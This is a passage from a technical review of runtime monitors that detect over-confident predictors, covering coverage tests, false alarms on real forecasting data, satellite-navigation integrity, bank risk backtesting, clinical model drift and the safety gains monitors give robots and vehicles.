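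In one run, the training images included every type of object that appeared later, and the chart raised no alarm in 7,500 images. In another, the images used for training and correction included no birds or aeroplanes, but these made up half of the images from image 3,501 onwards. The chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, after roughly 16 pictures of the new types.

This is a realistic cause of over-confidence, and detection was fast for a chart with a false-alarm probability of only 1 in 100,000 per image while the classifier stays calibrated. But there was only one run of each kind. A chart with that false-alarm rate would process 7,500 images without an alarm about 93% of the time, but many charts with a somewhat higher rate would usually do so too. In practice, new types of object may appear only occasionally, and Franck and colleagues expect detection to take longer then.

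A repeat of the second run used four one-sided charts, each designed for a different fault. The charts for over-confident probabilities and for more vehicles than forecast raised an alarm, while those for under-confident probabilities and for fewer vehicles than forecast correctly stayed silent because neither fault was present. But an engineer who had installed only one of the two silent charts would have received no warning that the input contained objects absent from the classifier's training data.

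### Benchmarks with a known model

Dependent data are a difficulty for most tests on streams, including PITMonitor, which needs independent PIT values. Kurečka and colleagues avoid this by checking each prediction given the current state of the system. Successive states can then depend on each other to any degree, as long as the model gives the right probabilities for the next step. This is why their false-alarm rates stayed below 5% in every test, even though the data were sequences from moving or changing systems.

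The benchmark has 925 cases in 23 simulated environments. Eighteen are standard models from software verification, such as communication protocols, and five are grid worlds in which wind missing from the model pushes an agent off course. The proposed monitor missed 5.0% of the faults that an ideal monitor found, and it was usually at least as fast as competing monitors. It raised the alarm earlier than the monitor that uses only stated probabilities in 35% of runs and later in 12%, and most of the rest were ties.

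Results were much worse than the 5.0% average in the grid worlds, the environments that most resemble robot navigation. The grid worlds had little effect on that average because they supplied only 7,220 of the 210,221 runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm. In those 7,220 runs, a version of the monitor that also used the agent's coordinates found nearly twice as many faults as the standard version, so the standard version must have missed close to half of the faults or more. By the same reasoning, the two older types of monitor found at most a third and a fifth of the faults, respectively.

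Coordinates help because the wind blows the same way everywhere, so a monitor that is given the agent's start and end positions can combine evidence from many cells. A monitor that learns each cell separately gets new evidence about a cell only when the agent returns to it. For the cliff robot, this suggests recording the direction of each position error as well as whether it was a miss. An average over a large benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to any one application.

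### One year of weather forecasts, three verdicts

Valentin's weather example uses the daily high temperatures recorded at one station in 2016. The forecaster fits a regression to the previous 30 days and outputs a normal distribution for the next day. Valentin applies several tests to the same 365 forecasts.

| Test | What leads to rejection or an alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided test on the PIT | Any clear departure from the stated distributions | Rejects (p = 0.001) |
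| One-sided test on the folded PIT | Coverage more than 6.4 points short at any level | Passes |
| Binomial tests at 18 levels | Coverage too low at any level, with a stricter limit at high levels | Rejects |
| The same binomial tests with a two-point tolerance | As above, with two points of shortfall allowed | Passes |
| Running coverage bet at the 90% level | Evidence above 20 on any day | Alarm around day 100–150, then the evidence falls back |

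The data support a rejection, a pass, and an alarm that no longer seems warranted given later evidence. Unlike the one-sided tests, the two-sided test also reacts to errors other than low coverage.

That doesn't explain why the binomial tests reject a forecaster that the folded test passes, since both can be restricted to detecting low coverage. They disagree because the folded test allows a shortfall of 6.4 points at every level, while the binomial tests allow about seven points at the 50% level but only about five at the 90% level, where chance variation is smaller. The forecaster's coverage was too low at several high levels, where the folded test is more lenient. Planners usually rely on high levels, so the folded test is weakest in the range that matters most for safety.

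The running bet raises an alarm at the first strong run of evidence, while the other tests use only the total for the year. Suppose that the 90% intervals miss 22 times in the first 120 days and 33 times in the remaining 245. Total coverage is then 84.9%, so the forecaster fails the strict binomial test but passes both the folded test and the binomial test with a tolerance. With p_alt = 0.8, the running evidence is about 41 on day 120 and about 5 at the end of the year. These results are consistent because the forecaster did badly in the spring and somewhat better afterwards. Only the running bet would have given a warning in the spring.

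Skewed errors are a better explanation for the two-sided rejection than the small bias in the forecaster's mean to which Valentin attributes it. A bias of 0.1 °C would shift the cumulative probabilities by only about one percentage point, but with 365 forecasts a p-value of 0.001 requires a gap of about ten points. The errors would be skewed if, for example, many days were slightly warmer than forecast and a few were much colder. Adding a constant to every forecast would not fix skewed errors.

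An engineer who saw all five results before choosing a test could justify almost any decision about this forecaster. The engineer therefore has to fix the level, the tolerance and the test in advance. Even then, one year of data from one station is a small sample, and the example mainly shows how much these choices matter.

### Alarms in every run on real data

Han and Qu carried out a much larger test on recorded data, and the result was bad for the monitor. They used three large pretrained forecasting models and kept their weights fixed. A small adapter, run by a Kalman filter, corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. A monitor tracked the filter and triggered faster adaptation.

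At each step the monitor scored the squared forecast error relative to the filter's stated uncertainty. It compared this score with those from the previous 250 steps, and its evidence value rose when scores were unusually high. The monitor raised an alarm when this value reached 20, then reset it to 1. The 5% limit on false alarms requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

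Han and Qu used five public datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use, with 12,922 to 52,117 steps each. On each dataset, they ran three versions of the system with each of the three models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. All 135 runs had an alarm, compared with the roughly seven expected if the limit had applied. In the version with the complete monitor and response, the first alarm came after a median of 460 steps. Across all versions, each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

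The runs are far from independent, because the seeds and models reuse the same five recordings. A more accurate summary is that the monitor raised alarms on all five datasets. Han and Qu call the data "clean" because they added no errors to them, but weather and traffic change over time, so some of the alarms may have been responses to real changes rather than false alarms.

Two control experiments support the result. The first fed the same monitor independent synthetic scores for up to 52,117 steps. At most 1 of 60 runs had an alarm in any condition, so the monitor's code and its 250-step window don't explain the result. The second ran the whole system, including the filter and its response to alarms, on synthetic data with a smooth pattern and independent noise. All 60 runs had between 33 and 42 alarms, the first always within 67 steps, even though the data had no drift that could have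 caused them.

### Overlapping outcomes and the feedback loop

Part of the problem is how the system measured its errors. It forecast the next 96 steps at every step, so successive outcomes shared 95 of their 96 values. One unusual value therefore enters 96 successive scores, and the monitor counts it as 96 pieces of evidence. Using only every 96th score would remove the overlap but leave only about 135 to 540 test scores per run.

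The system also revealed all 96 values immediately after each forecast, which is common in research but impossible in operation, where the last value arrives 96 steps later.

The other problem is that the filter changed while the monitor was measuring it. As the filter learns, its errors and its stated uncertainty both change, so scores from different times are not exchangeable even if the data are. An alarm also changes the filter's settings and therefore the next scores, which the monitor compares with scores from before the change. The second control shows that the complete system can raise alarms without any drift, but it doesn't separate the effect of the overlap from that of the learning or the response to alarms.

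Han and Qu replayed the scores through a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 10,000. The detector should have raised between one and five alarms per run on average, but the median was 320.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies the same failure with a detector whose threshold allows for dependence between successive scores. A version calibrated for independent data raised an alarm on all 180 saved streams, after a median of 167 steps. The version that allowed for dependence raised an alarm on 144, after a median of 5,076 steps. The 36 streams without an alarm all came from one dataset. Dependence over the length of a forecast therefore seems to explain the alarms on that dataset and many of the early alarms on the other four. The alarms that remain on those four could come from real change or from dependence over longer periods, such as seasons.

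Seasonal drift is a plausible cause of false alerts. *TRACE-C* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in power-grid data, mentions a detector with fixed reference data that produced 62 alerts in one episode. About 90% of them appeared to be artefacts of seasonal drift.

### When the response to an alarm does harm

Unnecessary alarms matter partly because the response to them can do harm. In Han and Qu's system, an alarm multiplied the filter's assumed rate of change by up to ten, an effect that faded over 50 steps. It also partly reset the filter's uncertainty estimate. Both changes give new data more influence. During the same 50 steps, the system turned off its protection against isolated outliers so that it would not treat a real change as a series of outliers.

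A disturbance in the weather data exposed the weakness of this design. Without the monitor, the adapter's error was very low until about step 18,400, then rose for a while and ended in a single huge error at step 18,536. With the monitor, the rise caused a new alarm every five to ten steps, so the response never faded and the outlier protection was still off when the huge error arrived.

With one forecasting model, the squared error at that step was about 115,000 with the monitor and 9,800 without it. The mean squared error for the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. In all six runs with the other two models, the error passed the limit for declaring the adapter unstable and stopping the experiment.

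Han and Qu tested the parts of the response separately. The partial reset alone made the same six runs unstable, while the faster assumed rate of change alone made none of nine unstable. The instability also required the immediate release of outcomes. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run became unstable, but the error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as without the monitor.

The response didn't help even with the problem it was meant to solve. On synthetic data with real, sudden changes, the adapter took about 140 steps on average to recover with the monitor and about 117 without it. Its final error was roughly four times as high with the monitor as without it.

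One part of the system, the filter's limit on the influence of extreme values, did work. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the outcomes with large spikes, the error on one dataset rose by 332% without protection and by only 15% with the limit. A simpler version with a fixed cut-off and no running evidence kept the increase to at most 5% on every dataset, but it made one model's error 9.5 times as high on the uncorrupted weather data. The 5% guarantee does not explain the benefit, because neither form of protection relies on it.

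Oda also measured how responses to alarms affect classification accuracy. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, retraining after an alarm raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one type of stream. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda recommends keeping the model in the second case. That advice doesn't directly apply to over-confidence, because a change of inputs can leave accuracy almost intact and still make the stated intervals too narrow.

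A robot's safest responses to an alarm are those that do little damage if the alarm is false. The cliff robot loses time if it stops after a false alarm, but it may lose track of where the edge is if it resets its position filter instead.

### What the real-data result means for over-confidence monitors

Han and Qu tested one adapter with one monitor configuration, and none of their data came from a vehicle or robot. Their result shows that an anytime-valid limit can fail completely in a realistic system, but not how often this happens.

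Their monitor also tests for changes in its scores rather than for over-confidence. The scores rise when errors grow relative to the stated uncertainty, but the monitor compares them only with recent scores. Constant over-confidence would therefore not by itself trigger an alarm, while a very cautious filter that became correctly calibrated could. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change in the data can leave the ranks of the scores uniform, and no monitor based on those ranks can detect such a change.

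Valentin's coverage bet requires correct coverage given the past but doesn't require exchangeable scores. A predictor can keep learning, or widen its intervals after an alarm, without breaking this condition. The feedback loop therefore threatens a coverage monitor less than it threatened Han and Qu's monitor. Overlapping outcomes remain a serious problem because one unexpected event can cause a long run of misses.

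None of these studies ran a coverage monitor on recorded data from a robot or vehicle, so its false-alarm rate on such data is unknown. Han and Qu recommend that anyone citing an anytime-valid limit also report the number of alarms on clean data and test the deployed software on data for which the limit should hold. They also found that a standard correlation test can mislead. It showed almost no correlation in the weather data, but only because the huge error had distorted the calculation.

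A vehicle developer could build such a test from existing driving logs by replacing the recorded outcomes with outcomes drawn from the predictor's distributions. The predictor is then calibrated by construction, so any alarm is false. The simulated outcomes would have to overlap in the same way as the real ones. For a pedestrian, for example, the developer would need to draw one continuous path consistent with every successive forecast, which is possible only if the predictor specifies how positions at different times are related. The replay should also include the response to alarms, since Han and Qu's monitor passed its test on independent scores but failed once it was connected to the rest of the system.

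## Records from service: satellite navigation, bank risk forecasts and clinical risk models

Air navigation, banking and medicine have compared predictors' stated uncertainty with actual outcomes for many years. Their records show what these checks achieve over long use and how much the results depend on conditions a robot may lack.

### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A pilot who uses satellite guidance to land in cloud can't see how far the displayed position is from the true one. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a stated bound on the position error. This is a prediction interval with an extremely high nominal confidence level. Each type of approach has an alert limit, the largest protection level at which the pilot may use the guidance. For approaches down to 200 feet, the limit is 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically.

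In North America, receivers can get the figures for this calculation from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) operates. Ground stations at surveyed positions measure the errors in GPS signals, and WAAS broadcasts corrections and error bounds through geostationary satellites. The receiver combines the bounds with the positions of the GPS satellites overhead to calculate a standard deviation for its vertical error. The vertical protection level is 5.33 times that standard deviation. A normally distributed error would exceed this level about once in ten million times.

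Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, define hazardously misleading information as a true error larger than the protection level. When this happens, the pilot has no sign that the position is unsafe to use. WAAS has a short period, called the time to alert, in which to correct the problem. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) counts an event only if 6.2 seconds pass without a correction.

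The permitted probability of such an event is about one in ten million per approach. Designers treat this as a budget and divide it among the possible causes. Suppose a satellite fault occurs in one approach in 10,000, and the designers allot half the budget to such faults. The monitors may then miss at most one fault in 2,000. A monitor that detects only 95% of faults, the rate tested in the sweep plan above, would use up the whole budget even if faults occurred in only one approach in 500,000.

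Walter and colleagues stress that the limit applies to every approach, even at the worst time and place where WAAS offers the service. Designers may average a dangerous condition with safer ones only if it is rare and random, meaning that nobody could predict it from the time, the place or anything the system observes. The cliff robot with 72% coverage near the edge and 92% elsewhere would fail this rule, because it can estimate its distance from the edge.

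### How a receiver checks itself

A receiver that uses GPS without WAAS depends on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, according to the *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008). The basic version of this check has four steps:

1. Find the position and clock error that best fit the measured distances to all the satellites in view.
2. Subtract the distance implied by that position from each measured distance.
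3. Square the differences, divide each by its expected variance, and add up the results.
4. Warn the pilot if the total exceeds a threshold.

The receiver has four unknowns (three coordinates and its clock error), so it can always fit measurements from four satellites exactly, and the check can't detect an error. With a fifth satellite, the measurements can disagree. With six satellites and normally distributed errors of the expected size, the sum of the squared residuals, each first divided by the expected error size, exceeds 23 about once in 100,000 independent checks.

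This check, like a test of a Kalman filter's innovations, needs no reference position, and it has a similar weakness. If the distance errors match the pattern that a position 30 m higher would produce, the wrong position fits perfectly and the receiver gives no warning.

Walter and colleagues contrast WAAS with conventional GPS correction systems outside aviation, which assume there is no fault unless a consistency check fails. The designers of WAAS had to allow for faults just too small for its monitors to detect. An engineer could treat a coverage monitor the same way. The bet with p_alt = 0.8 may not detect a shortfall from 90% if coverage is above about 85.5%, so the engineer would assume coverage is that low even when the monitor has raised no alarm. If the errors are normal, widening the intervals by 13% would bring coverage back to 90%.

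### The WAAS record

The FAA checks the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) by comparing calculated positions with surveyed ones at 41 sites, once a second. In the last quarter of 2025, it made about 320 million comparisons and found no hazardously misleading information. There has been none since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000.

The error came closest to the protection level that quarter at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, where the horizontal error reached 38% of it. The FAA gives a lowest safety margin of 2.97 for the quarter, but it calculates that margin when the error is largest in metres. When the error was largest relative to the protection level, the margin was about 2.7. The largest vertical error was 11.1 m, at Iqaluit in northern Canada during a solar storm, when the protection level was about 45 m.

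WAAS is therefore far from calibrated in the ordinary sense. If vertical errors were normal with the spread implied by the protection levels, about 30 of the 320 million comparisons should have exceeded the bound. No vertical error reached a third of its bound. The bounds are wide because they have to cover faults and storms that are usually absent.

This caution makes the service less available. Solar storms disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that delays GPS signals. When WAAS detects a disturbance, it raises its error bounds, which can push the protection level above the alert limit. During the quarter, guidance down to 200 feet was available 100% of the time in Memphis, 98.9% in Barrow, Alaska, and 87% in Puerto Vallarta.

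WAAS issued about 1.7 alerts a day during the quarter. It sends an alert when its error bounds no longer cover the errors in its corrections for a satellite. The receiver then gives that satellite less weight or excludes it.

### Why the record can't prove the requirement

The FAA calculates outage rates for approaches lasting 150 seconds, and the quarter contained about 2.1 million such periods. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in ten million takes about 30 million independent periods without a failure, or 14 such quarters. But neighbouring sites share satellites and solar storms, so the number of independent periods is much smaller. An average over all sites and seasons also wouldn't show that each approach met the limit.

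The safety argument therefore depends on threat models, which describe every known condition that could push the error beyond the protection level. Walter and colleagues call threat models the most important lesson of the certification and the part that was originally most lacking. After concerns about the design arose in late 1999, the FAA formed an expert panel, which changed several components over its first two years. GAO's *National Airspace System*, a 2000 report by the US Congress's auditors, put the extra cost at $200–240 million, compared with the FAA's 1994 estimate of $508 million for the whole development. The auditors attributed the latest difficulties mainly to the integrity requirement.

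This is difficult partly because real errors come from a mixture of conditions. Walter and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 simulated errors, 2,900 from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and 100 from one with a variance of 4. If an engineer modelled them all with a single normal distribution of the same overall variance, its 90% intervals would cover about 90.5% of errors, so a coverage monitor would not raise an alarm. But errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations would occur about once in 5,800 times, instead of the once in ten million implied by the single distribution. Engineers need to understand what causes the errors before they can separate such mixtures, for example by collecting data during severe solar storms.

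### The Basel test of bank risk forecasts

Banks that trade in financial markets forecast their value at risk, the daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. A forecast is over-confident if larger losses occur more often than that. The Basle Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, tells banks in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to count these excess losses, or exceptions, every quarter over the latest 12 months. That is about 250 trading days, so a sound model should average 2.5 exceptions.

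The table gives the error rates that the Committee calculated for different rejection thresholds, assuming independent days.

| Reject at this many exceptions or more | Sound model (99% coverage) rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 96% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
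| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

No single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee chose three zones. Up to four exceptions puts a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red. A sound model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with 98% coverage falls inside it about 44% of the time. A model with 95% coverage has five times as many exceptions as it should, but still falls outside the red zone about 20% of the time.

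These differences in coverage matter more than they seem. If trading results are normally distributed, a loss forecast that covers 97% of outcomes is 1.88 standard deviations, and one that covers 99% is 2.33. A bank whose 99% forecast covers only 97% of outcomes therefore understates its 99% loss by almost a fifth.

A better statistical method would help little with so few outcomes. Under the limit from Agrawal and colleagues, an anytime-valid monitor with a 5% lifetime false-alarm rate would need at least 765 trading days on average, about three years, to detect that a model's coverage is 98%. A sound model also has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once over ten separate years.

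### The capital penalty

Banks must hold capital in proportion to their forecast losses, and the test determines the multiplier. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes the current rules, which keep the same zones as in 1996 but call the middle one amber. The multipliers are now lower and apply to a different measure of risk.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier | Increase over green, current rules |
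|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 3.00 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The penalty works much like Valentin's advice to widen the intervals of a predictor that fails. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's coverage is 98%, not the intended 99%. If results are normally distributed, the 99th-percentile loss is about 1.14 times the 98th-percentile loss. The Basle Committee therefore raised the multiplier of 3 by about 14%, or 0.4. It noted that heavier tails could require larger increases.

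Under the 1996 framework, only the red-zone penalty is meant to be automatic. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the penalty applies, but the bank can avoid it by showing that its model is sound. The Basle Committee suggests breaking the results down by trading unit and documenting the cause of each exception. A programming error is more serious than bad luck, and a loss far beyond the forecast is more worrying than one just past it.

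Even the red zone has a narrow exemption. A sudden market change can cause many exceptions for a single reason, which breaks the assumption that days are independent. The supervisor may then just require the bank to update its model quickly. In April 2020, the European Central Bank similarly lowered another part of the multiplier for a time to offset exceptions caused by the pandemic's market turmoil. A response fixed in advance is therefore hard to maintain when a fault affects everyone at once.

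The test result also depends on which profit figure is used. A bank's forecast assumes that it holds the same positions until the next day, but its actual profit includes trades made during the day and fees from customers. Trading can cause exceptions that don't reflect errors in the model, and fees can hide exceptions that would have revealed such errors. The Basle Committee urges banks to test against both the actual profit and the profit they would have made with unchanged positions.

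Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks, when a calibrated 99% forecast would have had about 74. As with WAAS, exceptions were rare because the bounds were much too wide. This is good evidence against over-confidence in those years, but it doesn't show how quickly the test would have detected a bad model.

The current rules also test individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year must switch from the bank's own model to a standard formula. This is close to runtime assurance, with the formula as the fallback.

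### Calibration drift in hospitals

Clinical risk models estimate the probability of an event such as death or kidney failure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes research that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates.

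Guan and colleagues explain how this can happen with a sepsis model developed in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, then used in one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, a patient whose stated risk is 30% has a true risk of about 49% in the second hospital. The model understates every patient's risk, but their ranking doesn't change. The usual measure of ranking ability would not reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out.

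*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested a detector on data from COVID-19 patients in New York City. Three types of model predicted whether a patient would survive for 28 days after admission. Treatments, survival rates and the mix of patients were changing rapidly, and the models were less well calibrated for later patients than for those in the development data. The detector measured calibration over the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the measurement after every 500 new patients, and triggered an update when miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the originals.

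A window of 2,000 patients gives a precise but slow measurement. If 20% of patients die, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.9 percentage points. If the true rate suddenly falls to 12% while the model still predicts 20%, the average gap after 500 new patients is two points, because three-quarters of the window still comes from before the change. With a threshold of three points, the detector would respond after 1,000 new patients, plus the 28 days needed to learn whether the last of them survived.

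Clinical monitors also need to detect errors in both directions, since understated risk can leave patients untreated and overstated risk can lead to unnecessary treatment. They usually check the patient population as a whole, which *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes as current practice. That paper trained surgical risk models on operations from 2013 and followed them through 2023. Like the overall check on the cliff robot, a population-wide check can hide opposite errors in different groups.

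Treatment makes the outcomes harder to interpret. If doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent a death, the patient's survival makes the model look too pessimistic. The same problem arises when a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian who then takes a different path from the one the car predicted.

### What carries over to autonomous systems

The fields differ in how soon practitioners learn the outcome, how well they understand the errors, and whether they have agreed on a response in advance.

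| Field | When outcomes arrive | Basis for the error model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation (WAAS) | Within seconds, at surveyed stations | Physical causes and reviewed threat models | Wider bounds; no guidance above the alert limit |
| Bank risk forecasts | Next trading day | Past market movements | Higher capital multiplier |
| Clinical risk models (COVID-19 study) | After 28 days | Past patients | Model update above a threshold |
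| Robot with a learned predictor | At the next position fix, or never | Training data | Chosen by the designer |

WAAS has the strongest record, but its method is the hardest to transfer. Its stations can measure errors that also affect distant aircraft, because receivers in the same region share most satellite and ionospheric errors. A robot operator could install surveyed markers and use the errors measured there to set wider intervals for a whole fleet. This would help with shared faults, such as a bad software update or a map error, but much less with a perception model whose errors depend on the scene in front of each robot.

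The threat models are a bigger obstacle. Engineers can list the ways a satellite clock or the ionosphere can go wrong, and physics limits how large many of the errors can be. Learned predictors have no comparable theory, so a bound that fails only one time in ten million would depend on extrapolation that nobody could justify. Engineers can apply two of the panel's rules without such a theory: require adequate coverage in every observable situation, and assume that a fault just below the monitor's detection limit is present.

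The Basel test is easier to copy because it needs only a count of hits and misses. But its table assumes that errors on different days are independent, so a developer would have to space out a robot's checks or recalculate the table for dependent errors.

Graded responses would also suit robots. The cliff robot could widen its margin at a first threshold and stop at a second, so a false alarm at the first would delay it only a little. Banks can wait for a quarterly count because their capital absorbs losses in the meantime, but the robot has no such reserve near the edge, so it has to widen its margin before it gets there.

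## How much safety a monitor adds

A correct alarm prevents an accident only if the predictor's over-confidence would otherwise have caused one, the alarm comes early enough, and the fallback works.

### From alarm to avoided accident

Four events describe this chain for a single mission:

- O: the predictor becomes over-confident.
- M: the over-confidence would cause an accident if nothing intervened.
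- T: the alarm sounds while the fallback can still prevent the accident.
- F: the fallback prevents it.

The probability that the monitor prevents an accident is then

P(O) × P(M | O) × P(T | O, M) × P(F | O, M, T)

where the vertical bar means "given". The conditions matter. An engineer can't use the monitor's overall detection rate for the third factor, because dangerous faults may develop faster than harmless ones and leave less time for an alarm.

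Suppose a fleet of cliff robots completes 10,000 missions, with these assumed probabilities:

| Step | Probability | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor becomes over-confident | 2% | 200 |
| This would lead to a fall | 10% of those | 20 |
| The alarm comes in time | 65% of those | 13 |
| The fallback works | 80% of those | 10.4 |

The monitor prevents about 10 of the 20 falls. It would prevent only 16 even if every alarm came in time, because the fallback fails in a fifth of cases.

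The 65% is a plausible value for the coverage bet with p_alt = 0.8. Suppose coverage is 80% from the start of the mission, and a fall is equally likely at every step and comes after 150 predictions on average. If the time of the fall doesn't depend on the monitor's hits and misses, the alarm comes before the fall in 62–68% of cases. But if coverage drops only after 1,000 calibrated predictions, a single running product would raise the alarm before the fall in only about 1% of cases, so the monitor would prevent almost no falls.

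The monitor also causes needless stops. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it would needlessly stop up to 490 of the 9,800 missions with a sound predictor. In another 180 missions, the predictor is over-confident but no fall would have happened. If the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of these, that adds 162 stops. The total is about 650 needless stops, or 63 for each fall prevented. This could be worthwhile if a stop takes a few minutes and a fall destroys the robot. It would not be worthwhile for a vehicle in fast traffic, where the stops would cause as many accidents as the monitor prevents if just 1.6% of them led to a collision.

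The ratio also depends on how common the fault is. If the predictor became over-confident in 0.2% of missions instead of 2%, there would be about 500 needless stops for each fall prevented.

### Whether the fault would cause harm

The second factor, P(M | O), depends heavily on what the monitor checks. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) monitored quantities closely tied to safety. They simulated an underpowered car that must climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. For each system, a verification tool proved that a simplified model was safe under two assumptions. One monitor estimated the probability that the system's state was within the range the proof covered, and another checked whether recent observations agreed with the model. Multiplying the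 two monitors' probabilities gave an overall confidence that the proof still applied.

When the assumptions failed, the car reached the top in time in only 18% of cases, and the vehicle stayed within its limits in only 6%. A violated assumption therefore usually led to harm, although these rates depend on the simulated faults, such as a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin.

The combined monitor predicts safety violations rather than detecting over-confidence, although it checks observations against the model in a way similar to a calibration check. Given one safe case and one unsafe case, it gave the safe one higher confidence 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the vehicle, compared with 70% and 80% for the better single monitor.

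The monitors could also be over-confident. In the worst range of values, their confidence exceeded the observed rate of safety by 18 percentage points for both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for excess confidence, which removed the over-confidence for the vehicle but barely changed it for the car. The study measured how well the monitors predicted harm, but it could not measure how much harm they would prevent because neither simulation included a fallback.

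Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, studied faults that rarely cause harm. Their monitor learns rules that relate weather, scene, time of day and image quality to an object detector's mistakes. It predicts perception errors from these conditions and does not check whether the detector's confidence is too high.

The test used about 2,300 recorded road images. The detector missed at least one object in about 41% of them, but only about 0.5% had a hazardous miss, such as failing to detect a stopped car directly ahead. About one in 80 images with a miss therefore had a hazardous one. A hazardous miss in one image need not cause a crash, because in the scenario studied the vehicle loses track of the car only after nine consecutive misses and crashes after another five.

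They used three measures of a monitor's value:

- Safety gain is the share of images with an error that the monitor flags.
- Residual hazard is the share of images with an error that it doesn't flag.
- Availability cost is the share of images that it flags even though there is no error.

The table gives the results when only hazardous misses count as errors.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
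|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based monitor by Salvi and colleagues | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Random flags | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

In this test, Salvi and colleagues' monitor reduced availability only slightly, but it added no safety because it caught none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses. They nevertheless conclude that it can improve safety with little loss of availability. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it flagged 77% of all images, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 77% of the misses. There were too few hazardous misses to rank the monitors reliably, but the results give no good reason to use any of the monitors against this hazard.

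### Whether the warning comes in time

A coverage monitor has to wait for outcomes, whereas a monitor that predicts hazards can give a warning before anything has gone wrong. An early example came from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They designed a driver-warning system with a limit on the share of dangerous situations it misses:

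1. Collect past situations in which another car came too close, and record the distance that a trajectory predictor had forecast in each.
2. Forecast the distance to the nearest car in the current situation.
3. Rank this forecast among the recorded ones.
4. Warn the driver unless the current forecast is larger than nearly all of them.

With 30 dangerous examples and a 5% limit on misses, the system warns unless the new forecast is larger than all 30. If the new situation is also dangerous and is exchangeable with the old ones, each of the 31 forecasts is equally likely to be the largest. The chance of a miss is therefore 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

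This guarantee doesn't depend on the predictor's stated uncertainty. A predictor that always overestimated distances by five metres would get the same guarantee, because the recorded forecasts would contain the same error. But if its errors grew after the engineers collected the examples, the guarantee would no longer hold. A coverage monitor used alongside this one could help detect that change.

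The method needs only 19 examples to set a 5% limit on missed dangerous situations, because the limit is an average over all the sets of examples engineers might have collected. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed system misses at most 5% takes 59 consecutive successes. With 30 examples, about one system in five would miss more than 5%. Misses can also be correlated, which Luo and colleagues consider a small concern for an individual driver but a larger one for a company with many vehicles.

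On two sets of recorded driving data, the miss rate stayed within the limit, and many settings gave false warnings in less than 1% of safe situations. The misses were not strongly correlated. But no driver received the warnings, so the study can't show whether they would have prevented collisions.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used a monitor with a safety margin that adapts during operation. They simulated one racing car in a walled corridor and another on a track with other cars. At each step, the monitor forecasts the car's path for the next five steps, finds the smallest clearance, and subtracts a margin based on past forecast errors. It raises an alarm if the result falls below the required minimum.

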